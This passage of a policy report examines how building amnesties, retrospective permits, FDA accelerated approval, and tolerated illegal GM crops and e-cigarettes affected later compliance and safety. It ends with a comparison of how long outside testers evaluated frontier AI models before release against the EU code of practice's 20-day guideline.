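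The ministry could make a future window more believable by admitting only projects that had begun before it published the draft, and by charging violators more than they had gained. But developers could still hope for an exception from the Supreme Court, which spared every existing clearance when it banned the practice in 2025 and again when it restricted the practice in 2026. A developer who has already broken the rules would conclude that it is better to apply early, before the next ruling.

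## What building amnesties and retrospective permits did to later compliance

Italian builders have had longer than Indian developers to learn whether to expect another amnesty. Italy passed national building amnesties in 1985, 1994 and 2003. Owners have filed more than 15 million applications, according to IBTimes UK's *A plague of illegal buildings in Italy makes earthquakes deadlier*. Falco's study of Italy's coasts reports that only 0.9% of the country's 8,062 municipalities have never received an application. Yet the Constitutional Court describes an amnesty as an exceptional measure "destined to operate una tantum" (once only), in a ruling that Il Sole 24 Ore quotes.

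### Illegal building around Italy's amnesties

The closest thing to a direct test comes from Cresme, a research institute for the building industry. Agnew reported in *Planning amnesty may encourage yet more illegal buildings* that Cresme estimated the number of illegal buildings at 58,000 in 1993 and 83,000 in 1994, the year of the second amnesty, a rise of 43%. The 1994 amnesty covered only work finished by the end of 1993, so anyone who built in 1994 because of it was planning either to lie about the date or to wait for the next amnesty. Before the 2003 amnesty, an environmental campaigner predicted that illegal building would rise by 30% that year, but admitted that nobody had precise figures.

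A jump between two years is weak evidence without a comparison group. Recorded building offences on Italy's public coastal land also rose when there was no amnesty, from 2,412 in 2013 to 4,482 in 2015, according to Falco's figures.

The counts are also inconsistent. Almost 260,000 illegal homes were built between 1994 and 1998, according to a speech in the Italian Senate. Falco cites an estimate of 364,000 for 1994 to 2014. If both were right, people would have built only about 6,500 illegal homes a year after 1998, but Falco also cites a figure of 26,000 for 2013 alone.

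The rate of illegal building seems to have hardly changed over the long run. About 12.3% of the homes built between 1971 and 1984, before the first amnesty, were illegal. CGIA, an association of small businesses, recently counted 15.1 illegal buildings nationally for every 100 authorised ones, or about 13% of the total (CGIA 2023). These are different measures from different sources, and many other things changed in between. Still, the comparison gives no sign that three amnesties caused a general collapse in compliance or brought illegal building under control.

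Falco, drawing on earlier planning research, suggests as one possible interpretation that each amnesty set a precedent and that owners then built illegally because they expected another.

Econometric studies haven't settled whether amnesties encourage later illegal building. *The inequality – illegality nexus* (Germani, Castaldo and Ker, 2026) uses data on all 20 Italian regions from 2004 to 2019 to study whether illegal building is associated with income inequality. An earlier version, *Does income inequality affect illegal construction in Italy?*, reported that it is. But the data start the year after the last amnesty, so they can't show what an amnesty did. A better test, which nobody seems to have published, would use the fact that the 2003 amnesty was stricter about protected land. If the prospect of an amnesty encourages people to build, illegal building around 2003 should have risen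 more on ordinary land than on protected land nearby.

The amnesties probably encouraged some illegal building. The incentive is obvious and the 1994 figures suggest an effect, but its size is unknown.

Builders also have some reason to hope for a fourth amnesty. Two senators from the governing Fratelli d'Italia party proposed using the 2026 budget to reopen the 2003 amnesty, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Budget Law*. Latour's *Parliament under pressure for another wider-ranging amnesty* describes a second proposal that would cover the whole country and work done up to September 2025. Members of the governing majority later made another proposal to reopen the 2003 amnesty. Even when such proposals fail, they may keep builders hoping for another amnesty.

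### Demolition orders in Italy

The effect of an amnesty on a builder's decision depends on what would happen without one. The environmental group Legambiente has surveyed municipalities three times about how many of their demolition orders have been carried out. ANCE Reggio Calabria's *Abusivismo edilizio* (2018) reports the first survey's results, Biffi (2024) reproduces the second's, and Legambiente (2024) gave the third's to the Italian parliament.

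| Survey | Municipalities that answered | Orders | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1,804 across Italy | 71,450 | 19.6% |
| 2021 | Across Italy | 57,250 | 32.9% |
| 2023 | 485 in five regions | Over 70,000 | 15.3% |

The changes between surveys mean little because different municipalities answered each time. Campania's rate was 3% in the first survey and 19.6% in the second, but its towns are unlikely to have improved that much. The five regions in the third survey (Campania, Calabria, Puglia, Sicily and Lazio) had a combined rate of 18.8% in the second, not far from their 15.3% in the third. Municipalities with embarrassing records may also be less likely to answer.

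The differences between regions are probably real, though. In the 2021 survey, municipalities in Veneto had carried out 66.8% of their orders and those in Puglia 4%.

In the factory example, an owner has a 50% chance of being caught, loses 100 if the authorities demolish the factory and gains 40 if they don't. Building without permission loses money on average only if the authorities carry out more than 57% of demolition orders, which only Veneto and Friuli Venezia Giulia did. At Puglia's rate, the owner gains 37 on average, and knowing that an amnesty was coming would add only about 2. In Veneto, it would turn an average loss of 7 into a gain of nearly 40. Amnesties may therefore damage compliance most where enforcement works. Builders elsewhere hardly need one, except to make the property easier to sell or mortgage.

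Illegal building is also most common in the regions that demolish least. Legambiente's *Abbatti l'abuso* (2023) reports 42.1 illegal homes for every 100 legal ones in the South. Weak enforcement may have encouraged people to build illegally, but weak local government could explain both the illegal building and the low demolition rate. A town with hundreds of demolition orders will also struggle to carry out a large share of them. In the 2018 survey, the average coastal municipality had 247.

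Mayors responsible for demolishing houses depend on the votes of the people who live in them. Legambiente's *Abbatti l'abuso* (2021) describes a 2020 law under which demolition orders that had not been carried out would pass to prefects, who represent the national government in each province. This resembles handing a failing project to somebody who did not start it, which helped in some of the experiments on escalation.

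Amnesty applications have also piled up. Cresme guessed in 2013 that a million were still undecided, while IBTimes UK says a third of the 15 million are, which would be five million. Some date from 1985, so the owners have used their buildings for forty years without a decision.

### Turkey's 2018 amnesty and the earthquakes

Turkey has passed 14 amnesty laws since 1948, according to *Unconditional authorization* (Aksoy Khurami, 2024). In 2004 the government made unauthorised building a crime and announced that it would no longer tolerate the practice. But in April 2018 it offered legal status to unauthorised buildings that existed before that year. Owners declared their own violations, paid a fee and received a certificate, without having to show that the building was safe.

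The ministry issued 3,152,000 certificates, according to Istanbul city official Buğra Gökçe, whose figures appear in Duvar English's *2019 video of Erdoğan praising zoning amnesty in quake-hit province goes viral*. Of these, 294,166 were in the ten provinces devastated by two earthquakes on 6 February 2023, including 56,464 in Hatay and about 39,000 in Kahramanmaraş. The ten provinces had about 9% of the certificates but roughly 16% of Turkey's population, so owners there used the amnesty less than those elsewhere.

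Some amnestied buildings collapsed. *Before fatal collapse, Turkish building had skirted code thanks to Erdogan policy* (Gauthier-Villars and Thomas, 2023) is an investigation of the Trend Garden Residence, a seven-floor block of serviced apartments in Malatya where 29 people died. The building had been extensively remodelled without the necessary permits, and the amnesty later put it on the official register. Because the amnesty came after the remodelling, it can't have weakened the building, but it may have helped keep a weakened building in use.

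No study seems to have shown that buildings with certificates collapsed more often than others. Medya News' *Erdoğan makes U-turn on Turkey's construction amnesty* says the destruction in Kahramanmaraş demonstrates the danger of the amnesty, but doesn't give the number of collapsed buildings that had certificates. Researchers can't easily count them because the government has not released the locations of the approved buildings. Aksoy Khurami had to estimate where unauthorised housing was from more than 700,000 calls about the amnesty to the ministry's helpline, sorted into 973 districts. Many of the calls came from Hatay and its surroundings, but they don't show whether the callers' buildings collapsed.

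A proper test would match the certificates to damage surveys and compare certified buildings with others of the same age and height on similar ground. Even if certified buildings had collapsed more often, the amnesty might only have attracted owners of weak buildings. To blame the amnesty for the deaths, we would also need to know that the authorities would otherwise have strengthened, emptied or demolished those buildings. That is doubtful for most of them, because Turkey has demolished few unauthorised buildings.

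The evidence on later building is no better. Aksoy Khurami writes that each legalisation starts another round of construction, because people expect their buildings to be legalised sooner or later. An older study that Aksoy Khurami cites found that construction permits fell around elections, when politicians tend to promise amnesties. People may have been skipping permits in the hope of an amnesty, or they may have been building less.

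In 2019, President Erdoğan boasted that the amnesties had solved people's problems. After the earthquakes, he expressed regret over them. Builders who remember that the tough line of 2004 did not last may doubt that the amnesties are over.

### Retrospective applications in England

English councils decide on unauthorised work case by case. An owner who has built without permission can apply for it afterwards, and the council should treat the application like any other. If the council refuses, it can order the owner to put things back as they were, as Planning Portal's *Retrospective planning permission* explains.

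The only available success rate for retrospective applications comes from one council, whose officer posted it in *Retrospective applications* on a Planning Advisory Service forum. The council had refused 5 of 64, so about 92% succeeded. Across England, councils granted 87% of all planning applications they decided between January and March 2026, according to the official factsheet *Planning applications in England* (2026).

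This does not show that building first improves an applicant's chances. Three more refusals would have lowered the council's approval rate to the national one. The officer also said that the enforcement team encourages applications only when they have a reasonable chance of approval, so the worst cases may never reach a decision. Many of the 64 may have been for minor works such as extensions and fences, whereas the national figure also covers housing estates and offices. Householder applications made up 49% of those decided nationally. A fair comparison would match retrospective applications with ordinary ones for the same kind of work in the same area, but the official statistical release does not list retrospective applications separately.

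The Levelling-up and Regeneration Act 2023 gave owners fewer chances to seek permission for work they had already done. Previously, owners who were refused retrospective permission could often argue for it again when appealing against an enforcement notice. Now an owner who has already applied generally can't use that argument if the council issues the notice within two years of the end of the application. The Act also gave councils ten years to act against unauthorised building work, up from four, which makes it harder for owners to avoid enforcement by keeping quiet. Both changes took effect in April 2024. They should shorten disputes, but owners still get one retrospective application, so the incentive to build first is probably only a little weaker.

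### Irish quarries that came back for more

After the first judgment on the Derrybrien wind farm, Ireland created a procedure called substitute consent for projects that should have had an environmental assessment but didn't. The owner submits a study of the harm already done and possible remedies.

The national planning board, An Bord Pleanála, had received 141 applications for substitute consent by the end of 2017 and had decided 131 of them, according to a minister's answer in the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2018). The minister did not say how many the board had approved, and the board's *Annual Report Appendices 2021* does not list these cases separately, so we can't calculate an approval rate.

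The board has refused some owners. Under the original rules, many of them first had to show exceptional circumstances to get leave to apply. The board turned down one quarry in March 2020, as the Irish High Court's *Maguire t/a Frank Pratt* records, and another the following month. Later that year the Irish Supreme Court found that the procedure still did not meet the EU's test of exceptional circumstances, The Irish Times reported in *Supreme Court rules substitute consent inconsistent with EU environmental law*.

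Parliament rewrote the rules in 2022 and defined "exceptional circumstances". It also let the owner of any kind of project apply for retrospective approval and future development at the same time, which only quarry owners could do before (LegalGuide.ie, *Substitute Consent*). This is efficient, but it also makes late approval more useful to an owner who wants to expand.

There is some evidence of repeat violations at individual quarries. Cartron Quarry in County Galway received substitute consent in January 2015, and its owner asked for leave to apply again in December 2019, according to a report by Caprani, a planning inspector. A later inspector's report concerns another request, for quarrying done since the first consent. At a different quarry, an inspector for An Coimisiún Pleanála, the board's successor, found that the owner had expanded the workings significantly while a 2021 application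 was awaiting a decision. A company in County Cork asked for leave again after being refused.

These cases are too few to show how common this is, but they cover the same quarries over time, which none of the Italian or Turkish figures do. They also suggest that a slow decision can benefit an owner almost as much as a favourable one.

### The case for amnesties

Defenders of amnesties can point out that the state will never demolish most illegal buildings. An amnesty at least brings them into the official records, where the authorities can tax them and perhaps make them safer, and it gives the people living in them some security.

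Amnesties raised modest sums per application, and Italian estimates put the costs higher. Turkey's amnesty raised about $2 billion, or roughly $630 per certificate. *La storia dei condoni edilizi insegna che è meglio non farli* (Stella, 2013) reports a calculation by Rome's council that it had collected €922 for each of the 506,578 applications it received under the 1985 and 1994 amnesties. Stella calls the total, about €467 million, very little compared with the cost of bringing services to the legalised houses. Cresme's researchers estimated that Italy's backlog of applications brought in €10–20 million but cost €80–100 million.

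Supporters of a bill in Lazio, the region around Rome, are much more hopeful, citing a study that estimates the uncollected revenue from tens of thousands of pending applications at €3.6 billion (Il Sole 24 Ore's *The proposed law*). That would be at least €36,000 per application, about 40 times what Rome collected. Unpaid balances may explain some of the difference, but the estimate looks optimistic.

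Governments can also tax hidden buildings without pardoning planning violations. *Ghost-House Busters* (Casaburi and Troiano, 2013) studied a programme in which Italian officials used new monitoring technology to find buildings missing from the tax records, and owners registered two million of them. Research published by the Robert Schalkenbach Foundation found that this enforcement raised the local tax base by an average of nearly €675,000 per municipality. *Ghost-House Busters* compared towns where the programme had more and less scope to find such buildings, and found that it helped local incumbents win re-election. Enforcement therefore doesn't have to lose politicians votes, although a tax bill is much easier for owners to accept than demolition.

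Repeated amnesties can keep bringing in money while making compliance worse. According to CGIA, Italy's 1973 tax amnesty raised about €25 billion after adjusting for inflation, and the tax and building amnesties of the 1980s raised almost €20 billion between 1982 and 1986. People were still willing to pay the second time. But some of them may have held money back because they expected to settle later on better terms, and revenue figures alone can't show how many did.

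The Turkish amnesty did almost nothing directly to make buildings safer, since it required no inspection. The government said it would spend the revenue on urban renewal, but Aksoy Khurami notes that this amnesty, unlike some earlier ones, did not lead to large redevelopment projects. An amnesty that required an engineer's report and any necessary repairs would be easier to defend, but it would attract fewer applicants because the owners of the most dangerous buildings would have the largest bills.

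The argument about poor households is the most convincing. Much of Turkey's early unauthorised housing belonged to people who had moved to the cities for work and found no legal homes they could afford. Aksoy Khurami cites research in Mexico that links legalisation to better housing for low-income families, who no longer had to fear eviction. The benefit doesn't always last, because legal title raises prices. In Turkey, many legalised homes became too expensive for families like those who had built them.

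Many beneficiaries were never poor, either. According to research that Falco cites, the illegal homes on Italy's coasts are mainly middle-class families' holiday and second homes. A government could reasonably let a poor family keep its only home if it is safe to live in. This does not justify legalising a holiday villa, but the Turkish amnesty was open to villas too.

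## Medicines, crops and other products sold before the evidence was complete

Turkey's amnesty legalised buildings without requiring evidence that they were safe. American drug regulators sometimes let a company sell a medicine before anyone has shown that it helps patients, but only if the company promises to run a trial to find out. The company has broken no rule, and the regulator knows from the start that it will have to decide again.

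### How accelerated approval works

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced accelerated approval in 1992, during the AIDS epidemic, for drugs against serious diseases with few treatments. A company normally has to show that a drug helps patients live longer, feel better or function better. Under accelerated approval, it can rely on a surrogate endpoint, an earlier measurement that is reasonably likely to predict such a benefit. For cancer drugs, this is usually the share of patients whose tumours shrink. The company must then complete a confirmatory trial. The FDA grants full approval if the trial succeeds and can withdraw approval if it fails. Each approval covers one use, so the FDA can withdraw approval for one cancer and leave the drug on sale for another.

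Once a company is selling a drug, it has little reason to hurry the trial, because it has to pay for the trial and may lose the product if the result is bad. Fewer patients also typically join a trial once they can get the drug from their own doctor (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, 2026).

Three recent counts of what happens after accelerated approval give similar results. *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval* is by Friends of Cancer Research, an advocacy group that supports the programme. *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals*, by the consultancy Precision AQ, leaves out vaccines, blood products and gene and cell therapies. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, by Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), follows the cancer approvals granted from 1992 to 2022.

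| Count | Approvals | Confirmed | Withdrawn | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends of Cancer Research, to December 2024 | 344 | 55% | 13% | 32% |
| Precision AQ, to December 2025 | 291 | 60% | 14% | 26% |
| Tibau and colleagues, to August 2024 | 166 | 61% | 18% | 20% |

In the cancer group, the median time was 3.1 years to confirmation and 3.8 years to withdrawal.

Many trials run late. In 2022 government inspectors found that, of 104 drugs with unfinished trials, 35 had trials past their original completion dates. More recently, *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* found that 18 of 67 unconfirmed American cancer approvals were past their deadlines. In 2026 the lymphoma drug Folotyn, approved in September 2009, was still on *Ongoing*, the FDA's list of unconfirmed cancer approvals.

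The lung cancer drug Zepzelca was on the same list. The FDA approved it in June 2020 for previously treated small cell lung cancer and expected trial results by February 2021. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) reports that the agency withdrew this approval on 30 September 2026, after a trial failed to show that patients lived longer. A newer approval, for using Zepzelca with another drug as maintenance treatment, remains in place.

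Precision AQ found that the median time to full approval fell from 46 months for drugs approved between 1992 and 2014 to 34 months for those approved since. The real drop may be smaller, because a drug approved in 2021 can only count as confirmed by the end of 2025 if its trial took less than five years. Drugs with slower trials are still in the last column of the table, and will raise the median when those trials finish.

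Only 34 of the 102 confirmed cancer approvals that Tibau and colleagues studied were for drugs proven to help patients live longer. They also found that drugs with a large benefit in the confirmatory trial reached full approval in a median of 2.3 years, compared with 3.9 years for the rest. Companies may delay trials of drugs they have doubts about, but a small benefit also takes a larger and longer trial to detect. A slow trial is therefore a warning sign about the drug, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the company is stalling.

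### Withdrawals are usually voluntary

The FDA has a better record of withdrawing approvals than the Italian towns have of carrying out demolition orders, most of which they left undone. Of the 31 cancer approvals on the FDA's list *Withdrawn*, 8 were withdrawn before 2021 and 23 between then and November 2024. In 92% of the withdrawals of all kinds that Precision AQ could examine, the company gave up the approval voluntarily after the FDA recommended it. Only three companies have appealed.

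The cost of removal probably explains part of this. Most of the companies on the cancer list kept selling the same drug for other uses, so they lost only some of its sales. Doctors also seem to stop prescribing a drug for a failed use fairly easily. *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval* (Craven, 2025) describes research on drugs that stayed on the market for another use. Doctors had already begun prescribing them less for the failed use after the bad trial result.

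RAPS's *Study* reports on three heavily used cancer drugs that later lost approvals because of negative trials. While those approvals lasted, more than a quarter of patients with the relevant cancers received one of the drugs instead of standard treatment.

### Makena, 2011 to 2023

Makena, a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth, had only one approved use. Its owner therefore stood to lose the whole product.

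- On 3 February 2011 the FDA approved Makena for women who had already had a premature baby. According to RAPS's *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*, the evidence came from a trial of 463 women.
- In 2019 the confirmatory trial, with about 1,700 women, found no benefit. Around 11% gave birth before 35 weeks whether they received Makena or a placebo.
- In October 2020 the FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing the approval, and the company asked for a hearing.
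- In October 2022 the agency held the hearing, and its outside advisers voted 14–1 for withdrawal.
- On 6 April 2023 the FDA's commissioner and chief scientist withdrew Makena and its generic versions with immediate effect.

Women had been receiving Makena for eight years before the trial's results came out, and they could keep receiving it for another four. Because the drug was already on sale, American women were hard to recruit, which delayed the trial and meant that most participants came from other countries, mainly Russia and Ukraine. This made the result easier to dispute, and the company argued that Makena might still work for some women at higher risk in the United States.

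BioPharma Dive pointed out that Makena was also the only approved treatment, and some doctors did not want to leave their patients with nothing. In early 2023 the company accepted withdrawal but asked for time to wind down sales, which the FDA refused. The refusal seems right, because patients lose nothing by stopping a drug that doesn't work, and Makena could cause blood clots, depression and allergic reactions, according to Fortune (2023). People who rely on a power line or a hospital are in a different position, because they would lose something that works.

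Fortune called the withdrawal of Makena the first time the FDA had forced the removal of a drug approved on promising early data. That is true only of drugs removed from sale entirely. In 2011 the FDA withdrew its approval of Avastin for breast cancer over the maker's objections, but the drug stayed on sale for other cancers. Measured from the FDA's proposal, the withdrawal took 11 months for Avastin and 30 months for Makena.

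### The 2022 reform

In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require, "as appropriate", that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval (Conti, 2025, *For the first time, FDA explains how it plans to implement*). Congress also required companies to report on their trials about every 180 days instead of once a year, and gave the FDA a faster procedure for withdrawing approval.

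FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (January 2025) proposes a definition of "under way". The confirmatory trial must have a realistic completion date and evidence of progress towards it, and must have started enrolling patients. The company can therefore recruit at least some patients before the drug goes on sale.

The best evidence for this rule is that cancer drugs whose trials were already running at approval reached full approval in a median of 2.8 years, compared with 5.6 years for the others. The gap was about the same when Tibau and colleagues included drugs that the FDA later withdrew, so it isn't just due to good drugs finishing sooner. But better-organised or richer companies may both start trials earlier and finish them faster. The trials for 81 of the 102 confirmed approvals had started in time without any legal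 requirement, so the rule can only speed up the minority that would have started late.

The faster withdrawal procedure has worked at least once. The FDA withdrew Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug, seven months after first proposing to, even though the maker appealed. The reform doesn't explain the general rise in withdrawals, because 14 of the 23 cancer withdrawals since the start of 2021 came before Congress passed it. Those 14 came after the FDA's cancer office reviewed unconfirmed approvals.

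It is too early to know whether confirmatory trials for drugs approved since the reform will finish sooner. The FDA granted 12 accelerated approvals in 2025, according to its *Accelerated Approval Council Activities Report CY 2025*, and most of the trials will take years. The approval of Forzinity that September shows how much discretion the phrase "as appropriate" leaves the agency. The drug treats Barth syndrome, which affects fewer than 150 Americans, and the FDA approved it before the confirmatory trial had begun enrolling. Its maker had planned to fund the trial by selling a voucher for faster review of another drug. It would receive the voucher only on approval, so insisting on the trial first might have prevented the trial from happening.

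Kaltenboeck and colleagues describe two harder cases in which a confirmatory trial had already failed. One was Ocaliva, a liver drug on sale since 2016. In 2024 the FDA refused it full approval but let the company keep selling it while the agency considered more data. In 2025 the agency found further safety problems, and the company withdrew the drug at the agency's request.

The other case is Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys. In its confirmatory trial, treated boys improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point movement scale, compared with 1.9 points for boys given a placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The FDA nevertheless gave it full approval for patients who could still walk and accelerated approval for those who could not. After several patients died of liver failure, the agency demanded that the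 company stop shipping it. Parents protested, and the FDA soon allowed treatment again for patients who could walk.

The FDA might have been just as lenient with Elevidys if it had been a new drug, although the case looks like a clear example of users' political weight. Parents had pushed for the treatment before it was on sale, and some of the trial's secondary measures improved. To isolate the effect of being on the market, somebody would have to compare the FDA's decisions after failed trials of drugs already on sale with its decisions after equally bad trials of new ones.

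Drugs with ordinary approval can also reach patients before an important study is complete. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) describes Tavneos, a treatment for rare autoimmune diseases. Some FDA experts opposed its approval in 2021, partly because there was little safety data. The agency approved it and ordered a safety study of 300 patients. By autumn 2025 the company had enrolled 21. Meanwhile the FDA had identified dozens of cases in which the drug had possibly or probably caused liver damage, one of the risks the study was meant to measure. In April 2026 the agency proposed withdrawing the drug.

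### What patients gained by not waiting

Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, estimated how much longer accelerated approval helped patients live on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. They studied 90 uses of cancer drugs approved this way between 2012 and 2020. About 178,700 patients received the drugs before the FDA had confirmed or withdrawn those uses, or before the end of 2020. These patients gained about 76,000 years of life in total, an average of roughly five months each.

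The gain was very unevenly distributed. Three approvals, for drugs against melanoma and lung cancer, produced 68% of it. More than half of the patients received drugs with no proven effect on survival, and 17% received drugs for uses that the FDA later withdrew. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained.

This is still a large benefit, and a strict rule of waiting for complete evidence would have prevented it. Nobody knew in advance which three approvals would matter most. Delay is very harmful when the patient may die within a year, so waiting is justified only if the value of deciding with better evidence is correspondingly large.

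But the estimate depends on how long patients would otherwise have waited. Naci and colleagues counted the whole period between accelerated and full approval as time gained. If companies could not have sold the drugs until they finished their trials, some would have finished sooner, which would make the true gain smaller than the estimate. Others, especially small companies with no other income, might never have finished, which would make it larger.

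Most of these benefits don't depend on letting trials run late. A company can sell a drug early while a trial is already recruiting, and patients lose little if the FDA promptly withdraws a drug that has failed.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Officials can also feel pressure before a product goes on sale. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees to the FDA, which in return promises to decide on 90% of applications by a deadline. When the dispute described here began, the deadline was ten months for most drugs and six for urgent ones. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

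Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that approvals bunched up in the weeks before review deadlines. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times. They also had 4.4 times the odds of later getting a "black box" warning, the most serious kind.

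These differences are large, but they come from a handful of drugs. Safety withdrawals are so rare that the true ratio for them could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 27.8.

The FDA replied that the data contained errors, and its economist Clark Nardinelli disputed the link. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected the data, repeated the analysis and reported in July 2008 that the link remained, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Carpenter and other colleagues published another study in 2012 with similar results. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli objected in *Time Enough for Safety* that this study also contained clear errors and did not account for obvious differences between the drugs that could explain the result.

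The theory that deadlines lead to rushed approvals is plausible and has some support, but neither side has settled the question, and the evidence isn't strong enough to estimate the size of any effect. The drugs still undecided near a deadline may be the ones that reviewers found difficult, and these might have caused more problems even if reviewers had unlimited time. A fairer comparison would be between drugs approved just before a deadline and those approved just after it, since reviewers presumably found both hard. But there are few drugs in either group, and a reviewer who lets a deadline pass may have a particular reason to.

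### Cotton in Gujarat

The FDA had decided to allow all these drugs onto the market, but users sometimes adopt a product before any authority has approved it.

In 2001 bollworms, caterpillars that eat cotton, ravaged fields in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some fields stayed healthy, and their seed turned out to carry a bacterial gene that makes cotton poisonous to the caterpillars. A local company, Navbharat Seeds, had been selling the seed as an ordinary hybrid. No genetically modified crop was yet legal in India, but farmers had planted thousands of hectares of this one, many without knowing what it was.

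In October, the national committee that approves genetically modified crops ordered the state to destroy the cotton. Farmers who faced losing their only income from the season protested. Much of the cotton had already gone to market, and the state did not fully carry out the order. In March 2002 the committee legalised genetically modified cotton for the first time.

The committee approved three hybrids from Mahyco-Monsanto, not Navbharat's seed. Mahyco-Monsanto had spent years on field trials and had applied well before anyone discovered the illegal crop. In June 2001 the committee had asked for more trials, so approval might have come a year or two later anyway. The illegal harvest had shown farmers that the gene worked and had made a ban harder to enforce, but it probably affected the timing more than the final decision. Unapproved seed was cheaper and continued to sell widely for years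 after 2002.

### Soy in Brazil

Brazil's biosafety commission judged Monsanto's herbicide-resistant soy safe in 1998, but a federal court blocked it pending an environmental impact study. Because the soy made weeds cheaper to control, farmers in the southern state of Rio Grande do Sul smuggled the seed from Argentina, where it was legal. By early 2003, most of the state's soy was probably illegal.

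President Lula's party had opposed genetically modified crops. But he took office shortly before the soy harvest, and destroying the crop would have ruined many farmers and deprived the country of valuable exports. In March 2003 his government allowed farmers to sell that year's crop. In September it let them plant the seed they had saved, for one season, if they signed a declaration accepting responsibility for any harm. It gave the same permission in October 2004. In March 2005 a new biosafety law made the soy permanently legal.

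The first of these measures is the easiest to defend, since the crop was already in the fields. The second legalised planting that had not yet happened. The government could have refused it with much less harm, although farmers said there was not enough conventional seed. Like India's one-time window for environmental clearances, each temporary measure gave people a reason to expect another.

The commission had judged the soy safe before most of the smuggling, so dependence on the crop does not explain that judgment. Dependence had a narrower effect, which was to undermine a court's requirement for an environmental study before commercial planting. Farmers had planted most of a state with the soy before the requirement could have any effect.

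### E-cigarettes in the United States

E-cigarettes had been on sale in America for about nine years when the FDA brought them under its tobacco rules in August 2016. From then on, every new product needed approval before it could be sold, and its maker had to show that selling it was appropriate for public health. The FDA let existing products stay on sale while their makers prepared applications. It first gave them two years, then in 2017 extended the deadline to 2022.

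Meanwhile, the share of high school students who had recently used e-cigarettes rose from 11.7% in 2017 to 27.5% in 2019. Health groups sued, and a federal judge ordered the FDA to bring forward the deadline, which eventually became September 2020. In that case, the head of the FDA's tobacco centre warned that suddenly removing e-cigarettes from sale could send former smokers back to cigarettes. This was a serious argument against sudden removal, since millions of adults used e-cigarettes, thousands of small shops sold them, and ordinary cigarettes are much more dangerous. But teenagers had become dependent too, and the long delay was part of what harmed them.

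Companies applied for FDA authorisation of more than six million products, mostly different flavours and strengths of e-cigarette liquid. The FDA refused the great majority and had authorised 39 by July 2025, so widespread use does not guarantee approval. But refusal often had little effect in the shops, which continued to sell large numbers of unauthorised disposable e-cigarettes, mostly from China.

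The FDA ordered Juul, the brand most associated with teenage use, to take its products off the market in June 2022, saying that the company's toxicology data were insufficient and contradictory. A court suspended the order the next day, and the FDA suspended it as well within two weeks. The agency cancelled the order in 2024 and authorised the products in July 2025. The approval may have been correct, because by then the FDA had reviewed more evidence and far fewer teenagers were using e-cigarettes. But Juul never had to stop selling its products during those three years, while a company with a new product would have had to wait without any sales.

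## How long AI models are tested before release

No authority seems to keep a public record of AI evaluations like the FDA's list of unconfirmed cancer approvals, so finding out how long outsiders tested a model means searching developers' system cards and testers' reports. The fullest collection is miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. An AI model did much of the research and miclchen spot-checked it, but the entries quote the original documents, and the British figures for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 match the system cards from their developer, Anthropic.

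Three organisations did the testing in the table below. METR is a non-profit that measures how much AI models can do without human help. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body, and SecureBio is a non-profit that works on biological threats. The counts of working days are rough and are not adjusted for public holidays.

| Model and launch | Tester | Time reported | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
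| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 5 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks | 11–15 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK institute | A week or less | Up to 5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK institute | 8 days | 6 |
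| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days | 3 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 |

The 15-day figure for o3 comes from OpenAI, its developer, and the three-week figure comes from METR. The two agree if OpenAI was counting working days.

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. None of the tests in the table lasted that long. GPT-5 came closest: METR received it 20 business days before launch and spent three weeks testing it. The UK institute had three business days to test Claude Opus 4.6. But three of these launches came before the code existed, and a minor update may not need 20 days. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, gives the same figure only for substantially novel systems.

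Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the extra time lets testers do different work. In three weeks or less, testers can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but they usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. A short test is therefore much better at finding a danger than at ruling one out. Charnock and colleagues assume that the number of testers stays the same, so a larger team might make up for some of the lost time. They also acknowledge that longer tests take up the developer's staff time and may delay the release.

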